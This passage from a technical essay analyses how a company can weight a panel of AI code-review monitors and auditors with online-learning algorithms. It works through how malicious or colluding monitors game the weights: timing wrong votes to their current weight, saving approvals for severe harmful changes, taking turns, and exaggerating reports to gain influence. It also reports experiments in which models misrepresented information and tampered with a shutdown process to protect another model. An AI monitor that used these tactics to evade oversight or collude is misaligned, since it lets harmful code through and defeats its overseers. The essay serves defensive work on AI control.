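2. Keep track of the lowest total recorded loss on the panel. The perfect monitor's recorded loss is at most $C$, so this number can never exceed $C$.
3. When it reaches twice the current guess, make it the new guess, lower the learning rate accordingly, and reset all the weights to 1.

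The guess at least doubles each time, so for $C=1{,}000$ there are at most nine restarts. The total true loss is of order $C\log C\ln N$, and Sima and colleagues suspect the extra factor of $\log C$ comes from their proof technique. In simulations with 16 to 4,096 monitors and grades designed to defeat adaptive rates, the restarting algorithm's loss grew roughly as $C^{1.03}$, compared with $C^{1.44}$ for a standard adaptive rate and $C^{1.07}$ when the true $C$ was known in advance.

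The method relies on a perfect monitor. If the best monitor has a true loss of $L^*$, a bad record could come from its own mistakes or the auditor's, so the lowest recorded loss no longer gives a lower limit on $C$. A version with different learning rates still works, but its loss is of order $C\sqrt{L^*}+C\log(L^*+C)\ln N$. For $C=100$ and $L^*=500$, that is about 3,700 before constants.

### Careful audits or cheap ones

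All these results treat $C$ as a fixed number. If an auditor is systematically wrong at a constant rate $r$, then $C=rT$, which grows with the number of changes $T$. With one verdict per change and $r=1\%$, the regret bound is 307 for 10,000 changes and about 21,000 for a million. Hedge's part of the bound falls from about 1.1% of changes to 0.1%, but the part due to wrong audits stays at 2%, so the aggregator is no longer guaranteed to be no-regret. With separate grades, the unavoidable part is of order $r\log N$ per change.

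The company might have to choose between 500 careful audits and an AI auditor that checks all 10,000 changes. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the careful audits are always right, they give a regret bound of 480. If the AI auditor's errors are systematic, its bound is $107+20{,}000\,r$, where $r$ is its error rate, so it has the better guarantee only if it is wrong on fewer than 1.9% of changes. If its errors are purely random, it has the better guarantee even when it is wrong on up to 39% of changes.

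The company can also use both, taking the AI auditor's verdict on every change and carefully auditing a random 5%. Where the two disagree, it corrects each monitor's loss by 20 times the difference. The resulting loss estimates are right on average whatever errors the AI auditor makes, and they are less noisy than estimates from careful audits alone because large corrections are rare. If the AI auditor is wrong on 2% of changes, a standard version of the Hedge bound limits regret to about 356, compared with 480 for careful audits alone and 507 for the AI auditor alone.

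## Malicious overseers and coordinated groups

Some overseers may give wrong verdicts on purpose, either because an attacker has tampered with them or because they favour the AI whose code they review. Hedge's regret bound covers this case because its proof assumes nothing about where the votes come from. As long as the audits are correct, a malicious monitor can influence the company only through its weight, and it loses weight each time its vote proves wrong. The earlier limit of about 550 expected mistakes, for a panel whose best monitor makes 500, still holds if the other nine monitors are malicious.

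### A million copies

AI monitors are easy to copy, so an attacker who can add one malicious monitor to the panel may be able to add a million. A million coordinated copies win every majority vote. Under Hedge, they raise the bound on extra mistakes only from 107 to 263, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the panel's size. The company has to raise its learning rate from 0.043 to about 0.105 to get this bound, which is 376 at the old rate.

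The million copies cause harm early because they start with almost all the weight. The company follows them until they have made about 131 mistakes, at which point their combined weight equals that of the one perfect monitor.

Some of the earlier guarantees hold up less well than others:

| Guarantee in the running example | Ten monitors | With a million copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Extra mistakes, every change audited | 107 | 263 |
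| Extra mistakes, 500 random audits | 480 | 1,175 |
| Total loss if a miss costs 100 and Monitor B is best | 1,710 | about 3,500 |
| Extra mistakes compared with the best committee | 186 | no useful limit |

The committee guarantee fails because each new monitor doubles the number of possible committees.

The company can avoid most of this increase in the bound if it knows which monitors are copies. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives a version of the bound for unequal starting weights, in which $\ln(1/w)$ replaces $\ln N$ for a monitor that starts with a share $w$ of the weight. If the million copies split one share and the ten original monitors keep one share each, the bound is 110.

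Weights help only once there is a record to learn them from. Before the first audit, the company needs a rule that works on a single case. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves limits on the error of a panel of AI judges when some of them are corrupted, but leaves correlated judges to future work. No rule that treats all judges alike can tell a coordinated majority of malicious judges from an honest majority.

In experiments, learned weights have improved the accuracy of teams in which most members were malicious. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, had teams of five language models answer questions, with three instructed to insert subtle errors. After each question, a model's credibility score rose or fell depending on how good the team's answer was and how much the model had contributed to it. On school mathematics, the scores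 raised accuracy from 23% to 43% for Llama 3.2 teams in one arrangement, and from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen 2.5 teams in another. Most other combinations also improved, though Mistral teams lost 7 points on research questions in one arrangement.

The method relies on a trusted coordinator and a stronger model that grades the answers, so it assumes accurate feedback. The adversaries had a fixed instruction to insert errors, whereas a malicious monitor could do more damage by choosing when to be wrong.

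### A monitor that reacts to its own weight

Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, study a panel of two. The honest monitor is right with probability $\mu$ on each change, independently of everything before. The malicious monitor knows the right answer and tries to make the company's total loss as large as possible. After each mistake, the company multiplies a monitor's weight by a fixed factor $\varepsilon$, which is Hedge with learning rate $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If the malicious monitor currently has a share $p$ of the weight, the company's expected loss on the next change is

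$$\begin{cases}1-\mu+\mu p & \text{if the malicious monitor votes wrong}\\ (1-\mu)(1-p) & \text{if it votes right.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong vote increases the company's loss now but lowers the malicious monitor's influence later. Etesami and colleagues first suppose that this monitor must fix its whole sequence of right and wrong votes in advance. They prove that, for any such sequence, the total loss over $T$ changes exceeds $(1-\mu)T$ by at most the order of $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The average loss therefore tends to $1-\mu$, the same as if the company followed the honest monitor alone.

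For a malicious monitor, voting wrong every time is close to the best fixed sequence of votes. Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm isn't very robust, since a naive attacker does about as much damage as a sophisticated one. But the damage is small in both cases. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a monitor that always votes wrong adds only about 1.3 mistakes in total, however many changes the company reviews.

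A malicious monitor that can react to its current weight does better. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple strategy in which the monitor's weight alternates between two values. Suppose $\mu=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and both monitors start with half the weight. The malicious monitor votes wrong when it has half the weight. Once its weight falls below half, it votes right until the honest monitor makes a mistake and the weights are equal again.

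| Malicious monitor's share of the weight | Its vote | Share of changes | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | wrong | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | right | 90% | 0.067 |

The company's average loss is 0.115, compared with 0.10 for the honest monitor. Over 10,000 changes, that is 1,150 mistakes instead of 1,000. The malicious monitor votes wrong on 10% of changes, the same rate as the honest monitor, so comparing their error rates would not distinguish them.

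Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the average loss above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.19 here. The small-loss bound for Hedge gives a tighter limit of 0.139, but the true maximum is 0.115. Compared with following the honest monitor alone, the company's expected loss is higher by $p$ when only the malicious monitor is wrong and lower by $p$ when only the honest one is wrong. Each time the malicious monitor loses weight and regains it, the company's expected loss therefore rises by the difference between two neighbouring values of $p$, which is at most $1/2-1/3=1/6$. The malicious monitor regains weight only when the honest one errs, so it can do this at most nine times per 100 changes on average. This adds at most 0.015 per change to the loss from following the honest monitor alone.

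#### Why a falling learning rate helps

A lower learning rate brings neighbouring weights closer together, so the malicious monitor gains less each time. If the rate falls as $\sqrt{8\ln2/t}$, it is about 0.024 after 10,000 changes. The monitor then gains about 0.006 instead of 0.167 by losing and regaining influence around equal weights. Chernov's general regret bound for a falling rate limits the damage from every strategy. With two monitors, the bound allows at most 83 extra mistakes in 10,000 changes and 833 in a million, so the average loss tends to the honest monitor's 0.10.

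This bound holds for the version of Hedge that applies the current learning rate to all past mistakes. Bayraktar and colleagues rely on a theorem about that version, but their update formula weights each mistake by the rate from the round in which it occurred, so early mistakes count for more. Under that formula, a malicious monitor could vote correctly on the first 8,100 changes, then vote wrongly on the last 1,900 and control almost all of those decisions. The company's average loss would be about 0.19, nearly twice the honest monitor's.

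A falling rate also makes the company slower to notice that a monitor has deteriorated after an update. If the company keeps the rate high for this reason, a malicious monitor has more to gain from reacting to its weight.

The strategy depends on information that the company may be able to withhold. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious monitor with no information about the right answers can do no better than vote at random. The monitor also needs to know its own weight, which it can work out if it sees the other monitors' votes and the audit results. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from their agents to discourage such gaming.

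The evidence for cases with more than one honest monitor comes from simulations. Etesami and colleagues found that four equally accurate honest monitors behaved much like a single honest monitor with their combined weight. They tested this only for monitors that were right half the time, so it may not hold for more accurate ones.

### Saving harm for the costliest cases

These results count every mistake equally, but a malicious monitor may care about only a few changes. Suppose five of the 100 harmful changes would do far more damage than the rest. Nine honest monitors each catch those five but miss 20 of the other 95. The malicious monitor catches all 95 and approves only the five severe ones.

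If the company assigns the same loss to every miss, the malicious monitor has the best record on the panel. It is then the comparator, and an aggregator with zero regret would miss the same five changes.

Hedge quickly gives this monitor most of the weight. Suppose each honest monitor has missed ten of the first 50 harmful changes, the malicious one has missed none, and their false alarms are similar. At the learning rate of 0.64 used earlier for costly misses, the malicious monitor then has more than 98% of the weight. If the five severe changes come next, the company passes 4.7 of them on average. After the fifth, the malicious monitor still has about 73% of the weight.

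The company can assign a larger loss to severe misses, for example 10,000 instead of 100. A single severe miss can then remove most of a monitor's weight, but only after the company has approved the change. The guarantee still allows 2.3 misses even with a perfect monitor on the panel, and all of them could be severe. The auditor must also be able to tell which misses were severe.

A coordinated group can use its members' good records one at a time. Suppose nine malicious monitors share a panel with one perfect monitor, and the company follows a random monitor from among those with no recorded mistakes. If all nine approve the same severe change, it passes with probability 0.9, and the company then drops them all. If a different monitor approves each of nine severe changes while the rest vote to block, the expected number that pass is

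$$\frac1{10}+\frac19+\cdots+\frac12\approx1.9.$$

The group does more than twice as much damage by taking turns. A regret bound applies to both cases, but it does not predict which changes will get through.

### When malicious auditors report the losses

All of this assumes correct audits. Suppose the company instead spreads the work across 100 AI auditors, each of which checks 100 of the 10,000 changes, and 20 of the auditors report false results. If all their reports are false, the corruption budget $C$ is 2,000 and the earlier bound of $107+2C$ allows 4,107 extra mistakes. That bound doesn't depend on who made each report, but Christiano's dissertation shows how an algorithm can use this information to learn whose reports to trust.

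Christiano's own setting is an online service with many users. The service makes each decision on behalf of one user, who then reports the loss. A dishonest merchant might pay some users for false reviews, so a low total reported loss means little. Christiano therefore counts only the losses of an unknown set $H$ of honest users. In the running example the auditors are the users, and the monitors are still the experts. If $u_t$ is the auditor assigned to change $t$, the regret for $H$ is

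$$\sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\hat\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\ell_{t,i}.$$

The algorithm keeps this low for every possible set $H$ at once. It doesn't need to identify the honest auditors, and they may be a minority.

#### How monitors learn when to sleep

Ideally, each monitor would be a sleeping expert that abstains whenever a dishonest auditor is on duty, so that false reports couldn't change its weight. Nobody knows which auditors are dishonest, but the company could in principle include a copy of each monitor for every possible set of honest auditors. That would require about $10^{31}$ experts. Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, gets the same kind of guarantee by having each monitor learn when to be awake:

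1. The company looks up which auditor will check the change. For each monitor, a small learning algorithm chooses a number between 0 (asleep) and 1 (awake) for that auditor.
2. The company follows each monitor with probability proportional to its weight times this number.
3. The auditor reports the losses, and the company updates the weights. For a sleeping monitor, it substitutes the aggregator's own loss.
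4. Each small algorithm compares its monitor's reported loss with the aggregator's. It learns to wake the monitor for auditors whose reports raise its weight.

If a dishonest auditor keeps marking a good monitor as wrong, the monitor's algorithm learns to put the monitor to sleep for that auditor, so the false reports no longer lower its weight.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one monitor did much better than the aggregator on the changes that honest auditors checked. Its small algorithm would have learned to wake it for those auditors, or for some other set that raised its weight nearly as much. The monitor's weight would then have grown until it exceeded the total weight of all monitors, which is impossible. So no monitor can beat the aggregator by much on the changes checked by any set of auditors.

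#### What this protection costs

In the dissertation, the additional regret per auditor is of order $\sqrt{k\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of changes each auditor checks and $\alpha$ is the share of dishonest auditors. For $k=100$ and $\alpha=0.2$, that is about 4.5 mistakes, omitting a constant factor. An auditor that ignored the others and ran Hedge on its own 100 changes would have regret of at most 10.7. If the honest auditors could identify one another, they could pool their reports and lower that bound to about 1.2 each.

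The benefit of sharing disappears if honest auditors are rare. The bound in Christiano's 2016 paper then contains the logarithm of one over the fraction of auditors who are honest, because each honest auditor has to find out which of the others to learn from. If only 10 of the 100 auditors are honest, this term is as large as the one for learning from scratch which of ten monitors is best.

The guarantee also protects dishonest auditors, because $H$ can be any set. On the changes they check, the algorithm learns to follow whichever monitor they praise. This makes sense for a website that serves each user separately, but the company wants to stop harmful code no matter who checks it. The theorem does not bound the true losses on changes assigned to dishonest auditors, so the company needs another way to protect those changes, such as a second check by someone it trusts.

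Copies are also much more dangerous among auditors than among monitors. A million copied monitors add only a logarithmic term to the bound, but the term for dishonest auditors grows with the square root of their number. With a million dishonest auditors, the bound would exceed the number of changes. Christiano lists this as an open problem and suggests that an entry fee for each user might cover the damage. A company can take the simpler step of controlling who becomes an auditor.

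### What could replace a social network

Christiano gets a better bound when the algorithm knows how users are related. On a social network, a dishonest user can create many fake accounts that befriend each other, but has a harder time befriending many honest people. Few friendships then connect honest and dishonest users, so the algorithm can use what it learns about one user to judge that user's friends. The additional regret per user is then of order $\sqrt{k\alpha_E}$, plus a term that shrinks as users have more friends, where $\alpha_E$ is the share of honest users' friendships that are with dishonest users. If this share is small, the bound can be useful even when each user makes only one decision.

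AI auditors don't have friendships, so the company would need another relationship that makes two auditors likely to be both honest or both dishonest. One candidate is a shared base model. Suppose the company runs 100 instances of each of ten models, for 1,000 auditors in total. Each auditor checks ten changes, and an attacker has corrupted two of the models. Ignoring constants, the total additional regret is about 1,400 without information about relationships. If the company links all instances of the same model, no link connects an honest auditor to a dishonest one, and the total falls to about 700.

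Links based on the model would be much less useful if the attacker had corrupted individual instances instead, for example through their prompts. The company might then need to link auditors that share training data, instructions or an administrator. Any of these links could work if the same cause is likely to corrupt both auditors.

The company should take the links from its own records, since a malicious auditor could lie about its origins. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) raises a similar objection to a method that picks answers by the agents' self-reported confidence. That paper also uses a graph, but its links show which agents can communicate, and agents that exchange messages needn't be equally trustworthy. Similar voting records are weak evidence too, because a malicious overseer can agree with honest ones until it votes on a change it cares about.

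### When every overseer colludes

In the worst case, all ten monitors cooperate with the AI that writes the code. If they approve every change and each miss adds 100 to the loss, the aggregator has zero regret but a loss of 10,000, as in the earlier example.

If the monitors voted wrong every time, the company could correct for this by adding ten experts that each reverse one monitor's vote, which would raise the regret bound only from 107 to 122. But colluding monitors could also vote in a way that is unrelated to whether a change is harmful. No way of weighting their votes could then do better than ignoring them, and the lowest expected loss would be 9,900, from blocking every change.

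Collusion might not require an explicit agreement. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes experiments in which some models acted to protect another model from being shut down. GPT 5.2 misrepresented information and tampered with the process at moderate rates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part in the shutdown. These results are only indirect evidence about code review, where approving a bad change doesn't save another model. But they suggest that a company can't assume an AI overseer will be neutral towards the AI it oversees, or that all models will behave alike.

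One honest monitor is enough to restore the guarantee. If Monitor B is honest and the other nine collude, the earlier limit of 1,710 still applies when the company audits every change. An independent monitor of moderate quality can therefore be more useful than several better ones that might collude. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, suggests that the rules could require an overseer to run on a different model from the agent it oversees, to reduce the risk of collusion between instances of one model. For some kinds of action, the framework also requires approval from several separately administered systems.

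If no monitor is honest, the company has to rely on audits by someone outside the panel. A random audit of 5% of changes has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the 100 harmful ones. But by the time an audit finds one, the company will have passed about 20 harmful changes on average. It will then know that the panel has failed, but it won't have a better monitor to give the weight to.

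## Overseers that misreport to gain influence

A monitor may also misreport to gain weight rather than to let harm through. A vendor might earn a fee each time the company follows its monitor, or a developer might train a monitor with its weight as the reward. Premise 2 then holds only if a monitor gains the most weight by reporting what it believes. Under some common ways of scoring monitors, it gains more weight by exaggerating.

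### How exaggeration pays

Suppose each monitor reports a probability of harm $q$, and the company scores it by *absolute loss*, $|q-r|$, where $r$ is 1 if the change is harmful and 0 if it isn't. This is a natural choice because the loss equals the chance of a mistake if the company blocks the change with probability $q$. A monitor that estimates a 30% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.42 if it reports 30%, but only 0.30 if it reports 0%. Over 100 such changes, of which 30 are harmful, its total loss is 42 if it reports honestly and 30 if it always reports 0%. At the learning rate of 0.043 used earlier, always reporting 0% leaves it with 1.7 times as much weight as honesty would, and about 170 times as much after 1,000 such changes.

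Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, show that under absolute loss a monitor always does best by rounding its belief to 0% or 100%. This can destroy the information the company needs, as in this example with two monitors:

| | Monitor 1 believes | Monitor 2 believes | Average belief | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 49% | 100% | 74.5% | 0% and 100% |
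| Harmless change | 0% | 51% | 25.5% | 0% and 100% |

The average belief reveals the right answer every time, but the reports are always the same. If half of the 10,000 changes are harmful, in random order, any aggregator that sees only these reports has an expected loss of 5,000. Each monitor's reports also have a loss of 5,000, so regret is zero and the theorem holds. But each monitor's beliefs would have had a loss of only 2,550. The aggregator's *belief regret*, its loss minus the loss of the best monitor's beliefs, is therefore 2,450.

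The obvious remedy is to update the weights with a proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty is optimal for a monitor that wants a high weight if and only if the weights are updated this way. The standard update with quadratic loss, $(q-r)^2$, meets this condition. The monitor that believes the probability is 30% now has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports honestly and 0.30 if it reports 0%.

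This remedy isn't enough if the company still judges its own performance by absolute loss. A strictly proper rule must give a higher average score to a monitor that always reports 50% than to one that is always certain and right half the time, even though their average absolute loss is the same. An adversary can therefore let the first monitor build up extra weight and then make it confidently wrong while the aggregator keeps following it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers extend this argument to rules that don't induce honesty, under mild technical conditions. They conclude that no natural algorithm, randomized or not, has vanishing belief regret for absolute loss. Their best randomized algorithm has at most 2.62 times the best monitor's loss in the long run.

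The company can avoid this impossibility by scoring decisions instead. Suppose it blocks a change whenever the monitor reports a probability above 1 in 101, and gives the monitor a loss of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. An honest report leads to the decision with the lower expected loss under the monitor's own belief, so the monitor has nothing to gain from a different report. Oversight loss is then proper, but only weakly, because all reports on the same side of the threshold have the same loss.

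### Honesty when only the next change matters

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that a monitor wants a high raw weight. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue that it would instead care about its share of the total weight, which determines how often the company follows it. A monitor with this goal can gain from misreporting even under quadratic loss.

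Suppose ten monitors have equal weights. Nine report a 0% chance of harm, and the tenth believes the chance is 50%. The company multiplies each weight by $1-\eta(q-r)^2$, with $\eta=0.5$.

| The tenth monitor reports | Its share if harmful | Its share if harmless | Its expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 12.57% |
| 62% | 17.1% | 8.2% | 12.66% |

If the change is harmful, the other nine monitors lose half their weight, so each unit of weight that the tenth keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The tenth monitor therefore reports a higher probability of harm than it believes. At a learning rate of 0.043, its best report is only about 51%.

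Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive with an algorithm called *weighted-score update*. If $p_{t,i}$ is the chance of following monitor $i$ on change $t$ and $\ell_{t,i}$ is its loss, then

$$p_{t+1,i}=p_{t,i}\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(\ell_{t,i}-\textstyle\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

A monitor gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight otherwise. The new shares already add up to 1, so the company doesn't divide by their total, the step that created the incentive to misreport. Each share is now a linear function of the monitor's own loss, so the monitor maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss. In the example, the tenth monitor's expected share is 11.13% if it reports honestly, compared with 11.06% if it reports 62%.

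The formula comes from *weighted-score wagering*, in which forecasters stake money on their predictions and those with below-average scores lose money to those with above-average scores. Freeman and colleagues treat each monitor's share as its money and stake a fraction $\eta$ of it on every change. Staking all of it could leave a good monitor with almost no weight after one bad forecast.

Regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 303 for ten monitors and 10,000 changes, compared with 107 for Hedge. This bound covers the monitors' beliefs as well as their reports. The proof also gives a small-loss bound. Under that bound, if a miss adds 100 to the loss and Monitor B is the best of the ten, the total loss is at most about 2,730, compared with 1,710 for Hedge.

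In tests on football forecasts that people submitted to the website FiveThirtyEight, the weighted-score update had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative update. Hedge did better than both. But all the algorithms received the same reports, so the tests measured only how much regret the new formula adds, not the benefit of more honest forecasts.

### Monitors that plan further ahead

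Weighted-score update is truthful only for *myopic* monitors, which consider only their share on the next change. A monitor trained on its total influence over a month would look further ahead. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two monitors and two changes. The first monitor believes the chances of harm are 70% and 60%, while the second reports 40% and 0%. The first can raise its expected share after both changes by reporting 69.9% instead of 70%. A monitor can gain the most from a good forecast when it holds half the weight, and the less extreme report helps keep its weight near half until the second change.

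The gain is about one millionth, even at $\eta=0.5$. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that standard algorithms are approximately truthful for far-sighted forecasters too. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) state the result for the Hedge form of Follow the Regularized Leader in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, and a monitor's best report differs from its belief by at most order $1/\sqrt T$.

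For 10,000 changes, $1/\sqrt T$ is one percentage point, ignoring a constant factor. A misreport of that size hardly matters when a monitor believes the chance of harm is 50%. But if a company blocks changes only when the reported chance of harm is above 0.99%, a monitor that believes the chance is 1.5% could report 0.5%, and the company would pass the change. Approximate honesty therefore protects the company least when harm is rare but serious.

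Sadeghi and Fazel also study a company that follows several monitors at once. One method adds random noise to each monitor's total loss and picks the monitors with the lowest noisy totals. The method is approximately truthful with Laplace noise but not with Gaussian noise. Laplace noise limits the factor by which a small change in a monitor's loss can change its chance of selection.

### A lottery that makes honesty exactly optimal

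*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first no-regret method that is exactly truthful for far-sighted experts. The method builds on a lottery for choosing the winner of a forecasting competition. Freeman and colleagues had already adapted that lottery to online learning but couldn't prove that its regret was low.

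Before each new change, the company runs a lottery for every past change:

1. It draws one monitor at random.
2. It gives that monitor a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the monitor's loss on that past change.
3. After all the lotteries, it follows the monitor with the fewest points.

A monitor's report on a change affects only that monitor's chance of getting a point in the lottery for that change. The chance rises linearly with the monitor's loss, so if the loss is strictly proper, reporting honestly minimizes the chance. This holds whether the monitor cares about the next change or a much later one.

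The company can't speed up learning by holding a separate draw for every monitor on each change. All the draws would depend on the same outcome, so a monitor's incentives would again depend on which outcome hurts its rivals. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a monitor can then gain by misreporting, even with just two monitors and two changes.

Drawing one monitor per change makes learning slow. Suppose one of the ten monitors has made 500 mistakes in 10,000 changes and another has made 1,000. On average they receive 512.5 and 525 penalty points, but the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 32, so the better monitor has the lower total only about 65% of the time. Under Hedge, the better monitor would have more than a billion times the other's weight.

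Regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ for $N$ monitors. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful method can do better than $\sqrt{TN}$, but they haven't proved it. The number of monitors therefore matters much more than it does for Hedge. This table compares the growth rates for 10,000 changes, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

| Guarantee | Rate | Ten monitors | A thousand monitors |
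|---|---|---|---|
| Honest monitors, or truthful for the next change | $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | 152 | 263 |
| Exactly truthful for far-sighted monitors | $\sqrt{TN}$ | 316 | 3,162 |
| Same, but the company sees one monitor per change | $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}$ | 1,000 | 4,642 |

Exact truthfulness roughly doubles the rate for ten monitors and multiplies it by twelve for a thousand. The actual bounds are much higher. For ten monitors, one term alone in the proof by Komiyama and colleagues is about 7,700, so the theorem gives the company almost no protection over 10,000 changes.

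The last row of the table is for bandit feedback. The company follows a random monitor on a fraction $(N/T)^{1/3}$ of changes, which is 10% here, and learns only from those changes. If it can run one extra monitor, chosen at random, on every change, the rate returns to $\sqrt{TN}$. The higher regret under bandit feedback seems to come from the monitors' far-sightedness. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$ without an extra monitor, but only for monitors that care only about the next change.

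#### Belief independence

The lottery's honesty guarantee requires *belief independence*. Each monitor must believe that the outcome and its rivals' reports on one change give no information about the outcomes and reports on other changes.

Suppose a monitor believes a change has a 30% chance of being harmful, while its only rival reports 0%. The monitor thinks that if the change is harmful, the rival must be unable to detect this type of vulnerability and will keep missing it. If the change is harmless, the rival is probably excellent and will win whatever the monitor reports. The monitor's report can affect the result only if the change is harmful, so the monitor does best to report close to 100%.

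AI monitors would have good reason to think this way, because a model that misses a vulnerability once will probably miss similar ones later. Belief independence is therefore a strong assumption for code review, and the exact guarantee does not hold without it.

### Letting monitors bet on their own advantage

All of these methods learn a monitor's weight from its record. That record doesn't show whether the monitor has an advantage in the current case, such as access to the relevant documentation. The company could ask each monitor how confident it is, but a monitor could exaggerate to gain influence. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) propose WALLA, a mechanism in which each model makes a bet along with its forecast and the size of the bet becomes the model's weight.

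In ordinary weighted-score wagering, a forecaster with stake $w_i$ and score $s_i$ receives $w_i(s_i-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the stake-weighted average score. A forecaster that expects to beat the average should bet as much as it can, and any other forecaster should bet nothing. The bets therefore reveal who expects to do well but not by how much. WALLA changes the payout to

$$w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i).$$

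The *leave-one-out baseline* $b_{-i}$ depends only on the other monitors' forecasts and bets. Monitor $i$ can't influence it, so the monitor does best by maximizing its own expected score, which means reporting its belief. This holds whatever the other monitors do, even if their reports change monitor $i$'s belief.

The term $c\,w_i$ lowers the payout per unit bet as the bet grows. If monitor $i$ expects to beat the baseline by $A_i$, its expected payout is $w_iA_i-c\,w_i^2$, so its best bet is $A_i/(2c)$ if $A_i$ is positive and zero otherwise. With $c=0.5$, a monitor that expects to beat the baseline by 0.2 should bet 0.2, and one that expects to beat it by 0.05 should bet 0.05. The first then has four times the second's weight in the combined forecast.

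An overconfident monitor overestimates $A_i$, bets too much and loses money, so it has a reason to learn from its payouts. The company may also have to subsidize the bets. With the settings that Luo and colleagues use, the company's loss is at most 0.5 per change, or 5,000 over 10,000 changes. A higher $c$ lowers this limit but shrinks the bets.

#### What the models learned

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to read its internal state and choose a bet. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Central weights" come from a network that could read all the models' internal states.

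| Test | Best single model | Equal weights | WALLA | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| School science, not used in training | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Medical research, four copies of one model, one given the relevant abstract | 87.6 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

The last row is the clearest success. The copies learned to bet heavily when they had the abstract and almost nothing when they didn't, so the combined forecast was nearly as accurate as the informed copy's. With different models, WALLA beat equal weights on all three tests but beat the best single model only on the medical exam.

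Another test shows why a model's confidence is a poor substitute for its bet. Luo and colleagues built forecasting problems in which useful evidence moves the correct probability closer to 50%, so the best-informed model is also the least certain. With four copies of a model, the average divergence from the correct probabilities was 0.61 when weighting by confidence, 0.26 with equal weights and 0.02 with WALLA.

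These experiments don't test honesty, because none of the models could change its forecast to gain influence. The bets also weren't fully rational. On the general-knowledge questions, the average payout was negative for all four models, although for two of them the loss was within the margin of error. A model that cared about its payout would have bet less or not at all.

### Forecasters that agree on what to report

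Most of these honesty proofs cover one monitor at a time, but two monitors may be able to gain by coordinating. Suppose one believes a change has a 20% chance of being harmful, the other believes 80%, and the company uses quadratic loss.

| | Combined loss if harmful | Combined loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| They report 20% and 80% | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Both report 50% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

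Their combined loss falls by 0.18 whatever happens. If the change is harmful, the first monitor gains 0.39 from the deal and the second loses 0.21. If it is harmless, the roles are reversed. The monitor that gains can pay the other 0.30, which leaves each of them 0.09 better off in either case. If both monitors belong to one vendor that cares only about their total, they don't need the side payment. This riskless profit is called *arbitrage*.

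Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that proper scoring rules are also truthful for groups, but they add up what each member expects for itself under its own belief. Each monitor in the example expects its own loss to rise if it reports 50%. The deal still works because their total loss falls under either outcome, and the members can share the gain.

Collusion also hides which monitor is better. Suppose one monitor always gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the other always gives it 20%. If they report honestly, their losses over 10,000 changes are 400 and 6,400, so the company soon learns which one to follow. If both always report 50%, each has a loss of 2,500 and their records are identical. A regret bound relative to their reports still holds, but the best monitor's loss, which the bound uses as its benchmark, has risen by 2,100.

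#### What it costs to rule out arbitrage

Even a single monitor can sometimes make a riskless profit if it knows the others' reports. In the first version of WALLA, the baseline is the average of the rivals' scores. If two rivals with equal bets report 20% and 80%, their average loss is 0.34 whatever the outcome. A third monitor that reports 50% has a loss of 0.25, so it beats the baseline for certain and profits from any small enough bet.

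The second version of WALLA prevents this by scoring the rivals' average forecast instead. That forecast is also 50% here, so the third monitor gains nothing. But this version lacks *normality*, the property that a monitor never benefits when a rival's forecast gets better, judged by the monitor's own beliefs. Suppose a monitor believes 50%, one rival reports 100%, and another with twice the stake reports 0%. The rivals' average is 33%. If the first rival changes its report to 50%, the average falls to 17%, which is further from what the monitor believes. The monitor then expects a higher payout, even though its rival's forecast has improved.

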